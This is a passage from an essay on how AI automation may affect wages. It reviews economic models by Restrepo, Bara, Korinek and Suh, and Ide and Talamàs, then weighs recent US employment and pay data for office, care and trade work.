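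Restrepo doesn't discuss Moravec's paradox, but his result implies that pay for automated work would eventually follow machine difficulty, measured by what the machine costs. The present mismatch would then apply only to wages set before automation. In Restrepo's limit, unlike today, having more cleaners wouldn't lower their pay, because each one would still save the same amount of computing.

This doesn't hold for supplementary work that only people do. Restrepo shows that such work pays less than the computing needed to replace it would cost, because there are so many workers that automating it isn't worthwhile. Hotel cleaning could be work of this kind, since hospitality is one of his examples. Hotel cleaners might then stay badly paid for much the same reason as strawberry pickers.

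Wages might become more equal, without cleaners earning more than programmers, because nearly every adult has the sensorimotor skills that Moravec described. Restrepo's model assigns each task to only one group of workers, but real programmers can also clean. If cleaning paid $40 an hour and programming paid $10, many programmers would become cleaners. They could all earn $40 as long as there was enough cleaning that machines were doing some of it too.

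If a shortage of computing power limits automation, Restrepo expects pay to change gradually. If a missing algorithm limits it, workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears suddenly when someone finds the algorithm. Cleaners' pay, for example, could rise for years and then drop soon after the first reliable cleaning robot appears.

### Higher costs for physical work

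In Restrepo's limit, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero, because computing grows and the number of workers doesn't. Marc Bara of ESADE Business School disputes this in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that physical tasks need far more computing. He describes this as dropping Restrepo's assumption that all tasks take the same amount of computing to automate. But Restrepo already allows that amount, α, to differ between tasks, so a higher α for physical work is not enough to change Restrepo's result.

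Restrepo finds that workers' share of income falls to zero because he assumes that computing grows forever. If computing stops growing, workers keep a share. Suppose it levels off at three times the amount needed to replace everyone's work, after machines have begun to do every kind of bottleneck work. By Restrepo's formula, workers would then receive up to a quarter of all income.

Workers also keep a share if machines can never do some essential physical task, however much computing they have. In Bara's version of this case, workers' share settles at a constant. This depends on his assumption that buyers always split their spending between cognitive and physical work in the same proportions (σ = 1). If σ were 0.5, spending would keep shifting towards the physical work that only people could do, and workers' share would approach 100 percent.

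Bara gives a numerical example in which spending is split equally between cognitive and physical work. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations, compared with 10²¹ for an hour of physical work. People work a billion hours a year in total. The economy starts with 10²² operations a year, and this supply grows by about 22 percent annually.

| Work | Computing needed to replace all of it | Years until there is enough | Workers' share of income afterwards |
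|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cognitive | 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 10²³ | 11.5 | 50% |
| Physical | 10²¹ × 10⁹ = 10³⁰ | 92 | 0% |

The 80-year gap depends heavily on how fast computing grows. A ten-million-fold difference in cost is about 23 doublings, and at 22 percent growth a year each doubling takes three and a half years. Korinek and Suh (2024) report in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that the computing used in leading AI systems has recently doubled about every six months. If the total supply grew that fast, the gap would be less than 12 years.

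The difference in cost is also very uncertain. Bara bases it partly on Erdil's article on Moravec's paradox, but Erdil attributes the brain's advantage mainly to better algorithms. If he is right, physical work may look too expensive to automate until someone finds a better method, and then quickly become affordable to automate.

### Whether people run out of harder tasks

Korinek and Suh also rank tasks by the computing they require, but they pay more attention to capital, such as machines and buildings. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. This makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. The effect on wages depends on whether capital grows fast enough to keep labour scarce.

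The model's main assumption is about how difficult human work can get. If there is no upper limit and enough of the work is very hard, wages can rise for ever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse to what an equivalent amount of capital earns. In one example, where the economy has ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent before machines can do 91 percent. Rising wages during automation are therefore weak evidence that wages will stay high.

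This is compatible with Restrepo's finding that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because he compares the result with an economy that has no computing at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after full automation are also no lower than in an economy with no automation, but they collapse compared with an economy like today's, where Korinek and Suh assume machines already do about 61 percent of tasks. Both models therefore allow total wages to fall below their present level.

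Korinek and Suh suggest treating cognitive and manual work separately, with a different range of difficulty for each, but they don't model this. Instead, they consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. Once machines can do everything a worker can, that worker earns only what capital earns, while a shrinking group of more skilled people earns ever more. If the hardest tasks for machines turn out to be physical ones, this group may not be small, because nearly everyone can do them. But Korinek and Suh think progress in robotics could soon affect manual jobs in much the same way as office jobs.

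### Two kinds of knowledge

Machines can also raise wages by making people more useful. Ide and Talamàs (2026), in *The Turing Valley*, model problems that require two kinds of knowledge. AI knows more than people about one and less about the other. In some firms, machines attempt the problems and ask a person for help when they fail. If each request takes a fraction *c* of the person's working time, the wage is

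(1 ÷ *c*) × the probability that the person can help when asked.

The effect of better AI on wages depends on whether people and machines can combine partial solutions. For example, an AI system might work out why a boiler has failed, while a plumber knows how to reach the broken part. If neither can use the other's partial solution, the plumber helps only with problems the plumber could have solved alone.

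The table applies the model to one set of values. Each score is a level of knowledge from 0 to 1, and difficulty is spread evenly over the same range. People score 0.5 in AI's strong area and 0.6 in its weak one, while AI scores 0.9 in its strong area. Each request takes half a person's time. The wage is measured in solved problems.

| AI's score in its weak area | Wage if partial solutions combine | Wage if only complete solutions help |
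|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When partial solutions can be combined, wages fall as AI improves in its weak area, because AI needs less human help. When only complete solutions are useful, wages fall at first, then rise slightly once firms have people attempt the problems with machines as helpers, because better machines then make people more productive. Improvements in AI's strong area don't lower wages in either case, and they raise wages whenever people and machines work together.

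If practical know-how is AI's weak area, better robots could lower pay in work where people and machines combine their knowledge well. But Ide and Talamàs's model covers knowledge and leaves out dexterity. They also assume that machines are plentiful and that all people are identical, so their model has only one wage and can't predict whether cleaners' pay would rise relative to programmers'.

### American jobs and pay so far

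If AI has begun to reduce the value of office work, American jobs and pay should show signs of it. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US looked for these signs in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), which Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

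The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports them, since jobs in finance, information and business services began to fall in late 2022 (Burning Glass Institute, *1 big thing*, 2026), well before AI agents could do much office work. These industries have kept growing with fewer workers, which could be due to AI or to companies cutting jobs they had never needed.

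In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. If the industries that now use AI most hired unusually many beginners during the boom, their entry-level share would have fallen even without AI.

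Workers without degrees seem to be doing comparatively well. Guastella (2026), in *What’s the truth about the blue-collar job ‘boom’?*, reports a Burning Glass analysis showing that the gap between their unemployment rate and graduates' has shrunk. A smaller gap could mean graduates are doing worse, other workers are doing better, or both. It could also shrink without machines making office skills less valuable, because building data centres creates work for electricians and lower immigration can make builders and carers scarcer.

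Pay has changed less than might be expected from the job figures. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, median hourly pay between May 2023 and May 2025 rose by about 7 percent for home health and personal care aides, 5 percent for accountants and 3 percent for software developers, compared with 6 percent for all workers. The gap between developers and aides narrowed slightly, at a rate that would take about 70 years to close it. Pay in the trades did not boom, at least at first. Electricians' median pay rose by only about 1 percent between May 2023 and May 2024, compared with 3 percent for all workers.

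These pay figures show change slowly because the bureau combines three years of survey responses. They also predate most of AI's progress in programming. Minimum-wage increases and a shortage of carers could explain why aides gained, and a weak technology industry could explain why developers fell behind. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues wrote that AI had so far had relatively muted effects on the labour market, and that the evidence on starting pay in the most exposed jobs was mixed.

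Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), writing for the consultancy McKinsey in *Workforce in motion*, forecast that over 70 percent of the employment in declining occupations could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. They expect the number of jobs to grow in health care, construction and management. More jobs in health care need not mean better pay for aides, because, as England and colleagues argued, carers' wages depend on what relatives and taxpayers will spend. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving and other areas of unmet need. If governments did so, carers' pay could rise without any change in what robots can do.

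To separate AI from these other causes, researchers could compare office jobs in the same industry that differ in how much of the work AI can do. Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom should affect these jobs similarly. If pay and hiring fell mainly in the jobs where AI can do more of the work, and fell after it became able to do that work, the evidence that AI was the cause would be much stronger.
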